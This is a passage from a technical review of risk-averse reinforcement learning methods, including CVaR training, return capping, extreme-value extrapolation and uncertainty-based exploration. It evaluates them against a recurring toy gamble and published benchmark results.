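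Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) object in *Return Capping* that an agent trained with soft risk can get stuck in the risk-neutral policy. This can happen with the gamble at L = 500. At α′ = 100%, the agent learns to gamble. As α′ falls, the CVaR gradient starts to favour the safe action only if the agent still plays safe on more than a fraction α′ of its choices. A policy that has settled on the gamble plays safe too rarely to meet this condition, so the agent keeps gambling.

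### The driving and server tests

In their second benchmark, Greenberg and colleagues trained an agent to drive a car closely behind an erratic driver for 30 seconds. The driver makes 20 random decisions per episode and brakes hard with probability 0.002 at each, so about 4% of episodes include hard braking. At α = 1%, CeSoR reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines. It kept a safer distance and avoided the rare crashes that the ordinary policy gradient caused. The standard CVaR gradient produced an agent with a worse CVaR than the risk-neutral agent.

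The third benchmark was a computing service in which an agent rents servers to keep waiting times short. A sudden surge in requests occurs about once in 72 one-hour episodes. The risk-neutral agent normally rented four servers and added more during a surge. The standard CVaR agent rented eight at all times. CeSoR normally rented five and also reacted to surges. Its CVaR cost, again at α = 1%, was 44% lower than the risk-neutral agent's, while its average cost was 7% higher. Compared with the standard CVaR agent, CeSoR had a 17% lower CVaR cost and a 33% lower average cost.

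These results are good evidence for combining the two remedies, at least for small policies. The networks had at most one hidden layer, with 16 or 32 units. The confidence intervals come from resampling episodes, so they do not measure how much the results would vary if the agents were retrained.

The rare events were also much more common than the catastrophe in the gamble. An ordinary batch of 400 episodes contains about 16 with hard braking, or five or six with a surge, whereas 400 risky draws contain an average of 0.4 catastrophes. If the gamble's catastrophe is a storm that the simulator controls, a first batch without a storm would push the sampler's storm rate towards zero. The sampler would then depend mainly on the 80 episodes drawn at the original rate, which would include a storm in only about 8% of batches.

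### Risk levels that decay like epsilon

Oh, Kim and Yun (2022), in *Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, also change the risk level during training, but they start at the opposite end, with risk-seeking agents. At first, their distributional agents compare actions by averaging only the top quarter of each action's estimated returns. The range then widens to all returns, which makes the agents risk-neutral, and in one version narrows to the bottom quarter. Oh and colleagues modelled this schedule on the decay of ε in epsilon-greedy exploration, which their agents also use.

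The soft-risk schedule determines which episodes update the policy, to prevent the agent from ignoring successes, and it lasts for 80% of training. Oh and colleagues' schedule determines which actions the agent takes, to encourage it to try those with a high best case, and it lasts for only 10,000 to 50,000 of eight million steps.

Oh and colleagues tested their schedule on team battles in the video game StarCraft, with five runs for each setting. The schedule raised the final win rate of risk-averse agents on seven of eight maps, and on the eighth the rate stayed at zero. On one of the hardest maps, it rose from 0.2% to 60.7%. The schedule also raised the win rate of risk-neutral agents on six maps. Longer schedules did worse. The tests measured how often teams won, so they are evidence about finding good strategies but not about avoiding rare disasters.

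In the gamble, this schedule would make the disaster happen earlier. Suppose the agent's estimates are accurate, L is 500, and the schedule runs from risk-seeking to risk-averse over 50,000 choices, with the two ends of the range moving one after the other at the same speed. The agent gambles until the range has narrowed to about the bottom half of returns, which happens 83% of the way through the schedule. By then it has caused about 40 catastrophes.

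*Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar linear schedule from risk-seeking to risk-neutral. *DRL-ORA* (2023) argues that a fixed risk level is often suboptimal in practice and adjusts the level during training without a preset value. That removes a hard-to-tune setting, but the designer no longer decides how much weight a catastrophe gets.

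### Capping returns instead of discarding them

Mead and colleagues keep every episode and cap the high returns. The agent maximizes

E[min(R, C)]

where C is the cap. They prove that any policy that maximizes this capped mean also maximizes CVaR, provided that C equals the α-quantile of returns under the best CVaR policy. The result follows from the optimization form of CVaR, because reducing the expected shortfall below a fixed cutoff is the same as raising the mean of returns capped at that cutoff.

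In the gamble at L = 500, the best CVaR policy always returns 1, so the correct cap is 1. With this cap, the safe action still scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 500 = 0.499, so the agent chooses the safe action. In a batch without a catastrophe, the cap makes risky and safe payoffs both count as 1, so the agent doesn't learn to prefer the gamble.

The designer usually doesn't know the correct cap, so Mead and colleagues move the cap C a little towards the α-quantile of the latest batch after each update. They also set a minimum for C, slightly above the CVaR of a very cautious policy, so that the capped returns do not all become equal. Moving the cap works in the gamble if the agent starts by choosing evenly between the two actions, because the 5% quantile of its returns is then 1. But if the agent starts by gambling nearly every time, the quantile is 2 and the cap rises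 towards 2. At a cap of 2, the gamble's average capped return is its full mean of 1.498, and the agent keeps gambling.

In longer tasks, each step's reward becomes the change in the capped running total, which works like the step-by-step shortfall rewards of Muni and colleagues. One test is a betting game in which the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each won with probability 0.8. An agent that bets everything each time finishes with 268 tokens on average but with none in 74% of games. A CVaR agent should finish ahead even in its worst games. The other tests include a driving task and two harder versions of the Guarded Maze.

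Mead and colleagues compared methods after equal numbers of environment steps. For the CVaR gradient, they could use either small batches or fewer updates to stay within that number, and they chose whichever worked better. They report that return capping consistently outperformed the baselines, including a new CVaR baseline they built on PPO.

### Quantile gradients

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, keep the CVaR gradient and add a second term that uses all the data. CVaR is the average of the quantiles below α, so they maximize

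(1 − ω) CVaR(α) + ω × (average of the quantiles at levels between 0 and α)

with ω between 0 and 1. The two terms have the same value, so the objective doesn't change. The benefit comes from how the agent estimates the second term. Unlike CVaR, a quantile of the total return has a step-by-step recursion. The agent can therefore learn a value for each state and quantile level from every transition, including those in successful episodes.

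In the simplest version, the agent adds the reward to a discounted estimate for the next state at a random quantile level, then compares the sum with its current estimate for level β. If the sum is higher, the agent raises the current estimate by an amount proportional to β. Otherwise, it lowers the estimate by an amount proportional to 1 − β. The resulting policy needs only the current state as input. Luo and Delage report a substantial improvement over the CVaR gradient and better results than other methods in tasks where they could verify that the learned behaviour was risk-averse.

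The extra term has the same weakness as QR-DQN when a catastrophe is very rare. If the lowest quantile level the agent learns is above 0.1%, the extra term equals 2 for the gamble. With the exact CVaR term, at L = 500 and α = 5%, the agent still refuses the gamble unless ω exceeds 0.9. But most batches give the agent no information about the CVaR term.

### CVaR Q-learning on a fixed budget

Q-learning with CVaR has a different difficulty, which Wu, Lei and Huang (2026), in *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning*, set out to fix. Their agent uses iterated CVaR and stores its values in a table. For each state-action pair, an inner loop estimates the cutoff where the tail begins, and an outer loop uses that cutoff to update the value. With costs instead of returns, the target for a sampled cost x above the cutoff y is

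y + (x − y)/α

At α = 20%, the target equals 5x − 4y, so a cutoff y that is too low by 1 makes the target too high by 4. At α = 1%, the same error makes it too high by 99. The correct cutoff also moves whenever the values change. Theory guarantees that the two loops eventually converge, but it gives no rule for dividing a limited number of samples between them.

Wu and colleagues kept the same objective but changed the training procedure in six ways. They tested the changes on daily Bitcoin trading with 27 market states, six possible positions and 856,000 sampled transitions, averaging over 20 random seeds. The average error, measured as how far the learned values were from satisfying the CVaR recursion, fell from 1.220 to 0.185. The first change, a separate step size for each state-action pair, raised the error to 3.530 on its own. Shrinking those step sizes as the values settled then reduced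 it to 0.612.

The largest later gain came from an exploration schedule, which reduced the error from 0.608 to 0.237. The agent takes the least-tried action in each state for the first 60% of the budget, and then acts greedily with probability 0.9. Another change pulls the cutoff towards sampled costs during the first 5% of training. It had little effect on the final error but prevented training from diverging when the inner steps were very small.

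Wu and colleagues then tested the policies on 918 later days, after transaction costs. (They write α = 0.6 for what is a risk level of 40% here.)

| Trading policy | Total return | Largest fall from a peak | CVaR of daily loss, worst 40% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive training | 23.6% | 6.5% | 0.41% |
| Fixed training settings | 19.2% | 17.8% | 0.50% |
| Constant 20% in Bitcoin | 11.3% | 12.6% | 0.42% |
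| Buy and hold | 35.4% | 52.2% | 2.10% |

The adaptive policy was much safer than buying and holding, but a constant 20% position had almost the same CVaR. The small tail loss therefore came mainly from holding little Bitcoin. The learned timing improved the total return and reduced the largest fall. The test covers one asset over one period, and a 40% tail is too wide to provide evidence about rare catastrophes.

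### Extrapolating the tail

All these methods weigh only outcomes that the agent has sampled. Extreme value theory allows an estimate to go further by fitting a curve to moderately bad outcomes and extending it. Pérez Mendoza and Godin choose a threshold u and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which losses exceed it. This distribution has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. Let s be the share of losses above u divided by the risk level α. As long as α is smaller than that share and ξ is below 1, then

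CVaR ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ]

or u + σ(1 + ln s) when ξ = 0.

The guard's charge in the maze fits this formula exactly. With u = 0, 20% of charges are above the threshold, and they follow an exponential distribution, so ξ = 0 and σ = 32. The formula gives 32 × (1 + ln 4) ≈ 76 at α = 5%, as found earlier, and about 202 at α = 0.1%. After 400 short trips, an agent would have about 80 charges above the threshold to estimate σ from, but on average fewer than one trip in the worst 0.1%.

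A lower threshold provides more data, but a higher one makes the Pareto approximation more accurate. Pérez Mendoza and Godin select the threshold automatically with statistical tests and use the ordinary sample CVaR if no threshold passes. The earlier version by Davar and colleagues had to re-evaluate the objective once for every policy parameter, which is impractical for a neural network. The new version calculates the whole gradient at once.

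The main test hedges a stock option at a risk level of 0.1%. The simulated stock occasionally jumps upwards, which makes the option very expensive for its seller. Two identical networks train on the same paths, one with the ordinary sample CVaR and the other with the extrapolated version. The table lists their hedging errors, where larger values mean larger losses.

| Hedging error | Sample CVaR | Extrapolated CVaR |
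|---|---|---|
| Mean, 100,000 ordinary paths | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 95th percentile, ordinary paths | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Mean, 3,000 extreme paths | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile, extreme paths | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest, extreme paths | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The extrapolated objective reduced the mean error by 43% on extreme paths, where the option's payoff is in its top 0.1%, and left the error on ordinary paths almost unchanged. The advantage persisted with 50,000 to 400,000 training paths, although more paths did not clearly improve either policy.

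The evidence for lower overall tail risk is weaker. In a separate comparison over four training runs, the extrapolated objective reduced CVaR faster at first, but the two methods had similar CVaR after about 20 passes through the data. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn against taking the result on extreme paths as evidence of an equal reduction in risk under ordinary market conditions.

Extrapolation also depends on moderate losses resembling extreme ones. Hedging errors do, because small jumps in the stock price cause smaller versions of the same loss. In the gamble, however, every ordinary payoff is 2, so there is no spread to fit a curve to and no sign of a possible loss of 500. The program would use the sample CVaR instead, with no gain over ordinary CVaR training.

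## Acting on uncertainty about values

An agent can estimate its uncertainty about an action and account for it when choosing, even when the data contain no sign of a catastrophe.

### Counts, ensembles and bootstrapped networks

The simplest estimate of uncertainty uses a visit count n(s, a), the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. The error of an average usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the agent can use a constant divided by √n as the estimate.

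An agent that sees camera images almost never meets exactly the same state twice, so plain counts are useless to it. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, use a pseudo-count instead. They train a second model to predict how often the agent encounters each state-action pair. If one more training step on a pair would raise its predicted probability a lot, the pair is unfamiliar. The pseudo-count is

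n̂ = 1 / (exp(κG/√t) − 1)

where G is the rise in log probability, t is the number of training steps so far and κ is a constant. When κG/√t is 0.001, the pseudo-count is about 1,000. The result depends on which states the model treats as alike, so a dangerous state that resembles familiar ones may get a high count before the agent has ever visited it.

An ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same task separately, starting from different random weights. Their predictions tend to be similar where they have plenty of data and to differ elsewhere, so the spread of the predictions is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Bootstrapped networks also differ in their training data, because each one trains on its own random resample, in which some experiences appear several times and others not at all.

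Suppose the agent has made 1,000 risky draws at L = 500, and one of them was a catastrophe. About 37% of resamples omit the catastrophe and average 2. Another 37% contain it once and average 1.498, and the rest contain it more than once. The networks' estimates therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.5, which matches the standard error of the average.

If none of the 1,000 draws was a catastrophe, every resample contains only payoffs of 2. All the networks converge on 2, so their disagreement vanishes even though the agent still has no data on the possible loss. A count gives the same uncertainty whether or not a catastrophe was drawn, which is an advantage here, but it doesn't indicate how large an unseen loss might be.

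### What the spread of returns measures

A distributional critic such as QR-DQN outputs many possible returns for each action, but their spread is a poor estimate of uncertainty about the action's value. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) explains why. The critic starts with arbitrary estimates, so if an action always gives the same return, any spread comes from incomplete training and disappears as the critic learns. If the returns vary, the spread mixes epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty, and only the epistemic part disappears with training.

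The demonstration uses ten actions with random rewards. The rewards have a standard deviation of 1 for the best action and 5 for the others. An agent that adds the learned spread to each action's estimated mean keeps choosing the noisy actions, because their spread never goes away.

In the gamble, the spread of returns can either understate or overstate the agent's uncertainty about the mean. After 1,000 draws without a catastrophe, a well-trained critic predicts 2 with no spread, even though the agent has the most left to learn at that point. After a million draws at L = 500, the spread of returns is 15.9, but the standard error of the mean is only 0.016.

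### One estimate, two rules

Once an agent has an estimate of its epistemic uncertainty, it can score each action by

estimated value + k × uncertainty

With a positive k, the agent seeks out actions it knows little about, which researchers call optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent treats an unfamiliar action as if it were as good as the data allow, so it either finds a good action or learns that the action is worse than it seemed. With a negative k, the agent avoids unfamiliar actions.

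After 1,000 risky draws with one catastrophe at L = 500, the gamble has an estimated value of 1.498 and an uncertainty of 0.50. With k = 1, the gamble scores 2.00 and the agent takes it, but with k = −1 it scores 0.996, just below the safe payoff of 1, and the agent refuses.

From then on, the agent that gambles keeps reducing its uncertainty, while the one that refuses may refuse indefinitely. Refusing indefinitely is a mistake for a risk-neutral agent at L = 500. At L = 2,000, the optimistic agent makes the larger mistake by continuing to gamble. If catastrophes occur at the average rate, it gambles until its uncertainty falls below about 1, which takes roughly 4,000 draws and four catastrophes.

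### A bonus from the upper quantiles

Mavrin and colleagues chose to seek uncertainty. Their agent picks the action with the highest value of

mean + c(t) × σ₊, with c(t) = c √(log t / t)

Here t is the time step and σ₊ measures how far the upper half of the learned quantiles lies above the median. The method uses only the upper half because an optimistic agent acts on how good an action might be, and because the distributions QR-DQN learned in the Atari game Pong were often lopsided. The multiplier c(t) falls at the same rate as the error in a quantile estimate typically does. As training proceeds, it suppresses the part of the spread that comes from real randomness.

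In the Atari experiments c was 50, so the multiplier fell from about 4.2 at step 1,000 to 0.06 at step 10 million. The multiplier depends on total time, not on how often the agent has tried a particular action, so a neglected action loses its bonus at the same rate as one tried a million times, much as under an epsilon-greedy schedule.

The bonus replaced epsilon-greedy exploration entirely. Across 49 Atari games, with three runs per game, Mavrin and colleagues report an average gain of 483% over QR-DQN in reward accumulated during training. A few games, especially Venture, had very large gains, so the average is a poor guide to the gain in a typical game. But the bonus beat QR-DQN in 12 of 14 games that are hard to explore. Replacing the falling multiplier with a constant made the results in Venture much worse.

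They also trained an agent in CARLA, the driving simulator that Tang and colleagues used. The agent lost one point for each collision or other infraction and earned a small reward for progress. It reached near-optimal safety scores about twice as fast as QR-DQN.

After training, two agents used the same critic over 1,000 episodes. One chose the action with the highest mean return, and the other, more cautious agent chose the action with the highest 10% quantile of return. The cautious agent hit pedestrians about twice in 105 km, compared with six times in 99 km for the other agent. It hit no static objects, while the other hit about 28. But it hit other cars about 150 times, compared with 64, although the average impact was half as strong. An agent can thus explore optimistically in training and act cautiously in use, but this cautious rule reduced some kinds of collision and increased another.

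Once the critic has learned the ordinary payoffs, the bonus for the gamble is zero because the median and every quantile above it equal 2, with or without catastrophes in the data. The bonus therefore neither encourages the agent to investigate the gamble nor signals its danger.

### Optimism and noisy actions

*Pitfall of Optimism* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2023) argues that the falling multiplier does not remove the preference for noisy actions. The agent still favours them early in training, when it collects most of its evidence. By the time it turns to other actions, the bonus is too small to make it explore them properly.

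They tested this on a chain of five states, adapted from a 2016 paper by Osband and colleagues on bootstrapped networks. The agent starts in the middle. The reward is about 10 at the left end and about 5 or 13, with equal probability, at the right end. The right end therefore averages 9, so going left is better on average. The agent of Mavrin and colleagues learned the right-hand returns accurately but visited the left end too rarely to learn its value. It kept going right even in runs where it had started by going left.

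Cho and colleagues then multiplied the bonus by a random number that was negative half the time, so the agent sometimes favoured noisy actions and sometimes avoided them. This agent found the left end. The chain is tiny and they designed it to expose the problem, but the comparison changes little besides the constant optimism, so it is good evidence that the optimism was the cause.

Cho and colleagues' full method assigns random weights to the learned quantiles each time the agent chooses an action, and the weights move closer to equal as training proceeds. The weights affect only the choice of action, while the learning targets use the ordinary distribution. They prove that the learned values converge to those of the best risk-neutral policy if the weights approach equality fast enough. On 55 Atari games, the mean score rose from QR-DQN's 559% of human performance to 1,121%, but the median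 rose only from 118% to 124%.

Random weights do not help with an unseen catastrophe, because any weighted average of returns that all equal 2 is still 2. The method is also designed to learn the risk-neutral policy, so a fully trained agent would gamble at L = 500.

### Driving away from the unknown

Crashing a real robot during training is expensive, so *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) uses uncertainty as a reason for caution. It trains a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast over rough ground. The agent has an ensemble of distributional critics, each predicting a full distribution of returns. It pools these distributions into one and chooses actions with a high CVaR under it.

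Pooling can give a single pessimistic critic a lot of influence. Suppose four critics predict a return of 2 with certainty, and a fifth predicts a loss of 500 with probability 50%. The pooled distribution contains the loss with probability 10%, so its CVaR at α = 10% is −500. The average of the five separate CVaRs is −98.4. Stachowicz and Levine prove that the pooled CVaR is never higher than this average, and they bound the gap by how much the tails of the critics' predictions differ.

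When the predicted catastrophe is rare, disagreement among the critics adds no caution beyond their own risk estimates. For example, if the fifth critic puts the probability of the loss at 1%, the pooled CVaR and the average are both −8.04.

RACER also limits the car's speed. The limit starts low and rises only if a higher limit would improve the CVaR. Training pushes the critics towards wide, uncertain predictions for speeds beyond the limit, so the limit tends not to rise until the agent has learned about speeds near it. To use this method, the designer must already know a class of actions that are fairly safe, such as driving slowly.

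On the real car, RACER failed twice during training and a standard soft actor-critic (SAC) agent failed four times. Two of the SAC agent's failures happened above 2 metres per second, and none of RACER's did. RACER's final speed was also 14% higher. The paper's introduction reports a reduction in failures of more than half, but its results table shows exactly half. With so few failures, the difference could easily be due to chance.

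The simulations provide better evidence. The table gives the average number of failures over five training runs of 250,000 steps. A failure was a rollover in the two driving tasks and a fall in Cheetah, a running task. The safety critic is a network that estimates whether an action will lead to failure, so the agent can reject dangerous actions.

| Agent | Flat ground | Bumpy ground | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
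| SAC | 287 | 363 | 152 |
| SAC with a safety critic | 245 | 265 | 63 |
| RACER | 69 | 100 | 11 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 165 | 23 |
| RACER without adaptive limits | 108 | 152 | 26 |

Accounting for epistemic uncertainty cut failures by about 40% in the driving tasks and by half in Cheetah. Without it, RACER still had far fewer failures than SAC, so most of the improvement came from the CVaR objective and the limits. MPPI, a planner that uses a model of the robot's movement, failed only once on average in Cheetah.

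RACER also drove faster than SAC in both driving tasks. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that frequent failures produce extreme returns that make it harder for the critic to learn accurate values. Performance was best at a moderate risk level of about 10% and dropped sharply at 5% or below. (In their notation these are α = 0.9 and α = 0.95.)

Even the best agent rolled over about once in 3,600 steps on flat ground, so it had plenty of failures to learn from. In the gamble, RACER would stop being cautious after a long run of draws without a catastrophe, because every critic would predict 2. If the critics had learned the true rate of catastrophes, the CVaR objective would keep the agent cautious even after they all agreed.

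### Optimism for a CVaR objective

An agent that maximizes CVaR still has to find out which actions have a good CVaR. Keramati and colleagues apply optimism to the whole distribution of returns. Let F(x) be the learned probability that the return is at most x. For every x below the highest possible return, their operator replaces it with

max(F(x) − c/√n, 0)

where n is the visit count and c sets the degree of optimism. The effect is to remove a probability of c/√n from the worst returns and assign it to the best possible return. The agent then picks the action with the highest CVaR under this altered distribution.

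The justification is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which gives a bound, proportional to 1/√n, on how far a distribution estimated from n samples is likely to be from the true one. If c is large enough, the altered distribution is therefore the most favourable one consistent with the data.

This optimism hides rare catastrophes. With c = 0.1, the operator removes a probability of 0.1/√n, which is at least 0.001 for n up to 10,000. The table shows the gamble at L = 500 and α = 1%, assuming catastrophes occur at their average rate and the highest possible return is 2.

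| Risky draws | Probability removed | Catastrophe probability left | Optimistic CVaR | Catastrophes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0032 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 40,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | −23.1 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | −43.2 | 1,000 |

The agent gambles until about 10,400 draws, when the optimistic CVaR falls below the safe payoff of 1, so it never reaches the last two rows. By then it has caused about ten catastrophes. There is a 9% chance that the first catastrophe comes within the first 99 draws. The agent would then stop sooner, because the operator would not remove all of the catastrophe's estimated probability.

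The problem is worse for rarer catastrophes. If a catastrophe has probability p, the operator removes all of that probability from the agent's optimistic estimate for the first (c/p)² draws, during which the catastrophe occurs about c²/p times. If p is one in a million, the agent causes about 10,000 catastrophes before the estimate includes any chance of one.

A value of 0.1 for c is also low for the inequality, which requires c to be about 1.22 for 95% confidence that the altered distribution is optimistic everywhere, even for a single action. With that value, the gamble's catastrophe would stay hidden for about 1.5 million draws, during which it would occur about 1,500 times. This happens because the operator allows for the same error at every return, although estimates of rare probabilities have smaller errors. After 10,000 draws, the standard error on a probability of 0.001 is only about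 0.0003.

Keramati and colleagues say that their method suits settings where some outcomes are "undesirable but not catastrophic". They aim to learn a good CVaR policy from little data, and they distinguish this from safe exploration, which tries to avoid very bad outcomes during learning. In simulations of machine replacement and medical treatment, their agent learned faster than agents using epsilon-greedy exploration.

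Their theory covers the evaluation of a fixed policy in an environment small enough for a table. They prove that repeated updates with the operator converge to a single answer. They also prove that, if c grows with the logarithm of the number of state-action pairs, this answer is, with high probability, at least as high as the policy's true CVaR for every state, action and risk level at once. Neither result covers an agent that changes its policy as it learns, and they give no bound on how much experience such an agent needs.

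Theory for a different objective, the exponential utility (the entropic objective with parameter θ), suggests that learning can require a great deal of experience. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2020) presents optimistic algorithms for this objective and bounds their regret, the total shortfall from the best policy during learning. The bound grows exponentially with the degree of risk sensitivity and with episode length. The paper also proves that this exponential growth is unavoidable for any algorithm whose regret grows only with the square root of training time.

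In the gamble, for example, with θ = 0.01 and L = 2,000, a one-in-485-million chance of catastrophe per draw would lower the risky action's score from 2 to about −68. The agent would need hundreds of millions of draws to rule out such a catastrophe by experience.

### Optimism under a risk constraint

A designer can also measure harm separately from reward and have the agent maximize its average reward while keeping the CVaR of the harm below a limit. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) found that a cautious agent of this kind can explore too little to find a safe solution.

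ORAC trains two networks to predict reward and several to predict the distribution of costs. During exploration, it is optimistic about both. It adds the disagreement between the reward networks to their average, and subtracts the disagreement between the cost networks from each predicted cost quantile. The agent then shifts its action slightly in the direction that improves the balance of optimistic reward and optimistic cost. It gives costs more weight when the optimistic cost is above the limit and less when it is below.

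McCarthy and colleagues first compared ORAC with WCSAC, the risk-averse algorithm it extends, on a version of the Guarded Maze used by Greenberg and colleagues. They ran each algorithm ten times. The short route had a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard was present, while the long route always had a cost of 4. The cost limit was 5 at a risk level of 5%, so the long route was the right one.

| Chance of a guard | WCSAC runs that found the long route | ORAC runs that found the long route |
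|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% | 30% | 80% |

Both agents also received a small hand-placed reward in one corner of the maze to encourage them to explore the long route. The results favour ORAC, but both methods did worse when the guard was less common. If the guard's probability were 0.1%, the short route would have a CVaR of 2.36, well within the limit, and the agent would be right to take it under this constraint.

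Results on larger tasks were less clear. In PointGoal1, a robot navigation task, ORAC earned slightly more reward than WCSAC at similar cost. In PointButton1, where some obstacles move, ORAC met the limit of 10 at a risk level of 50%, with a CVaR of 9.6, while WCSAC exceeded it with 11.9. At 25%, both exceeded the limit, ORAC by more. Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

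In CityLearn, a simulation of a building's energy supply with random power cuts, the agent could not prevent the cuts but could charge a battery to prepare for them. Both methods kept the worst 5% of costs within the limit. ORAC had the higher reward and kept the temperature within the comfort range slightly more often during power cuts.

McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC does not guarantee safety during training. It subtracts disagreement from predicted costs, so the agent is least cautious where its estimates of harm are most uncertain. This is reasonable in a simulator, but RACER does the opposite on a real car.

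### Caution that fades with data

*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) applies CVaR to epistemic uncertainty alone. The agent starts with a prior distribution over possible environments and updates it as data arrive. It calculates an action's expected value in each environment, then averages those values over the worst fraction of environments. Randomness within an environment affects only the expected value.

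Suppose the agent knows that the gamble pays either 2 or −500 but initially considers every probability of the loss equally likely. After 1,000 draws without a loss, the worst 5% of environments have an average loss probability of about 0.4%, so the gamble scores about 0 and the agent refuses it. After about 2,000 such draws, the score passes 1 and the agent would accept the gamble. Unlike a bootstrapped ensemble, this agent remains cautious when it has seen no losses, because its prior gives them some probability.

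The cautious agent would treat a thoroughly tested gamble just as a risk-neutral agent would. After a million draws with 1,000 catastrophes, the gamble's cautious value is 1.46, close to the true mean of 1.498, and the agent gambles. Wang and Zhou prove that the gap between the cautious value and the true expected value shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the amount of data. They consider this an advantage because the agent becomes less cautious as it learns. But the method does not fix the objective for a designer who finds a loss of 500 unacceptable, because the agent still takes the gamble once it has enough data.

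The agent may also never collect those draws, because with no data the gamble scores about −487. To allow some exploration, Wang and Zhou have the agent sample a few environments from its current beliefs instead of considering all of them. At a risk level of 5%, it samples 20 and uses the worst, so it would gamble only if all 20 had a loss probability below 0.2%. The chance of that is about 10⁻⁵⁴. Thompson sampling, the risk-neutral version that uses a single sample, would gamble on about one choice in 500. A prior that treats catastrophes as rare would make both agents gamble more often, so their behaviour depends heavily on the designer's choice of prior.

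Wang and Zhou could bound the regret for general reinforcement learning tasks only after adding an exploration bonus, which partly reverses the caution. They tested the version without the bonus on Frozen Lake, a grid of 16 squares with four holes, averaging over 500 runs and varying the chance of escaping from a hole on each attempt. Of the four risk levels they tried, 20% had the lowest regret when that chance was 60% or 80%. When the chance was 10%, so that a fall delayed the agent by many steps, a risk level of 1% had the lowest regret. It was only slightly better than a risk level of 10%, though, and took 253 seconds to compute, compared with 34 for the 10% level and 10 for Thompson sampling.

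## Fair comparison when agents explore differently

Many methods in this literature change both what the agent maximizes and how it explores. If an optimistic CVaR agent causes fewer catastrophes than a risk-neutral agent with epsilon-greedy exploration, the gap could come from the objective, the exploration, or a combination in which neither change works alone. More runs of the same two agents would measure the gap more precisely but not identify its cause.

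### A two-by-two design

The solution is to train four agents instead of two, one for each combination of objective (mean or CVaR) and exploration method (epsilon-greedy or directed). The gamble at L = 500 shows what the two extra agents add.

Suppose each agent makes 20,000 choices and estimates returns from its full record, and every thousandth risky draw is a catastrophe. The CVaR agents use α = 1%, and the epsilon-greedy agents keep ε at 0.1. The directed agents use the optimistic operator of Keramati and colleagues with c = 0.1, which shifts probability away from the worst returns while data are scarce. The table gives the number of catastrophes during training.

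| Objective | Epsilon-greedy exploration | Directed exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 19 | 20 |
| CVaR | 1 | 10 |

Once the experimenter switches off the random actions and the optimism, both mean agents gamble and both CVaR agents play safe.

Among the CVaR agents, optimism raised the number of catastrophes from 1 to 10, but the CVaR objective reduced it by more. A study with only the usual two agents would compare 19 catastrophes for the risk-neutral epsilon-greedy agent with 10 for the optimistic CVaR agent, and readers might wrongly credit optimism with some of the reduction.

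Comparing agents that share an exploration rule isolates the effect of the objective. The CVaR agent has 18 fewer catastrophes than the mean agent under epsilon-greedy exploration and 10 fewer under directed exploration. When the objective is held fixed instead, switching from epsilon-greedy to directed exploration adds 1 catastrophe for the mean agent and 9 for the CVaR agent. The effect of exploration depends on the objective because the mean agent gambles at nearly every step under either rule.

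Agents that share an exploration rule can still collect different data. With epsilon-greedy exploration, the mean agent makes 19,000 risky draws and the CVaR agent makes about 1,950. The difference in their results therefore includes the effect of each objective on what its agent samples. That effect should be included when choosing between two complete agents. Testing which objective makes better use of the same evidence requires giving both agents the same fixed dataset.

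*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) does this with a simulated car. A shortcut through three hazardous squares is better on average than a detour, but about 27% of drives along it end in a crash. Three agents plan from the same data without exploring. One maximizes the estimated mean, another maximizes CVaR using the same single estimate of each probability, and the third maximizes CVaR over a set of plausible probabilities. The CVaR agent with single estimates was unsafe while the data contained too few examples of the hazard, but it rejected the shortcut once the crash probability was known. The agent with a set of probabilities was safe throughout. Both CVaR agents used the same data, so the difference must come from how they treated uncertainty.

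Studies of agents that do explore often don't test every combination in the two-by-two design. In McCarthy and colleagues' guarded maze, where the guard rarely appears, a risk-neutral agent took the short, risky path. The cautious WCSAC got stuck and took neither path, while ORAC, which is both cautious and optimistic, found the long, safe one. The comparison lacks an optimistic, risk-neutral agent. That agent would probably also take the short path, which is better on average, but only a trial could confirm that optimism alone does not lead to the safe path.

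### The trials of the optimistic CVaR method

Keramati and colleagues compared exploration methods under the CVaR objective. Their main baseline was their own algorithm with epsilon-greedy exploration instead of optimism. Both versions used the same network and maximized CVaR, at a risk level of 25% in the main tests, so the objective could not explain a difference between them. A second baseline combined epsilon-greedy exploration with IQN, another distributional method.

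The comparison with the main baseline is slightly confounded because the optimistic operator changes the agent's learning targets as well as its exploration. The two versions would therefore learn different values even from the same transitions.

In the machine replacement task, a machine ages through 25 states, and in each state the agent either keeps the machine or replaces it, which ends the episode. Early replacement costs up to about 23. In the last state, replacing the machine costs about 10 with little variation, while keeping it costs 8 on average, but with wide variation. The policy with the best mean cost never replaces the machine, while the policy with the best CVaR replaces it in the last state.

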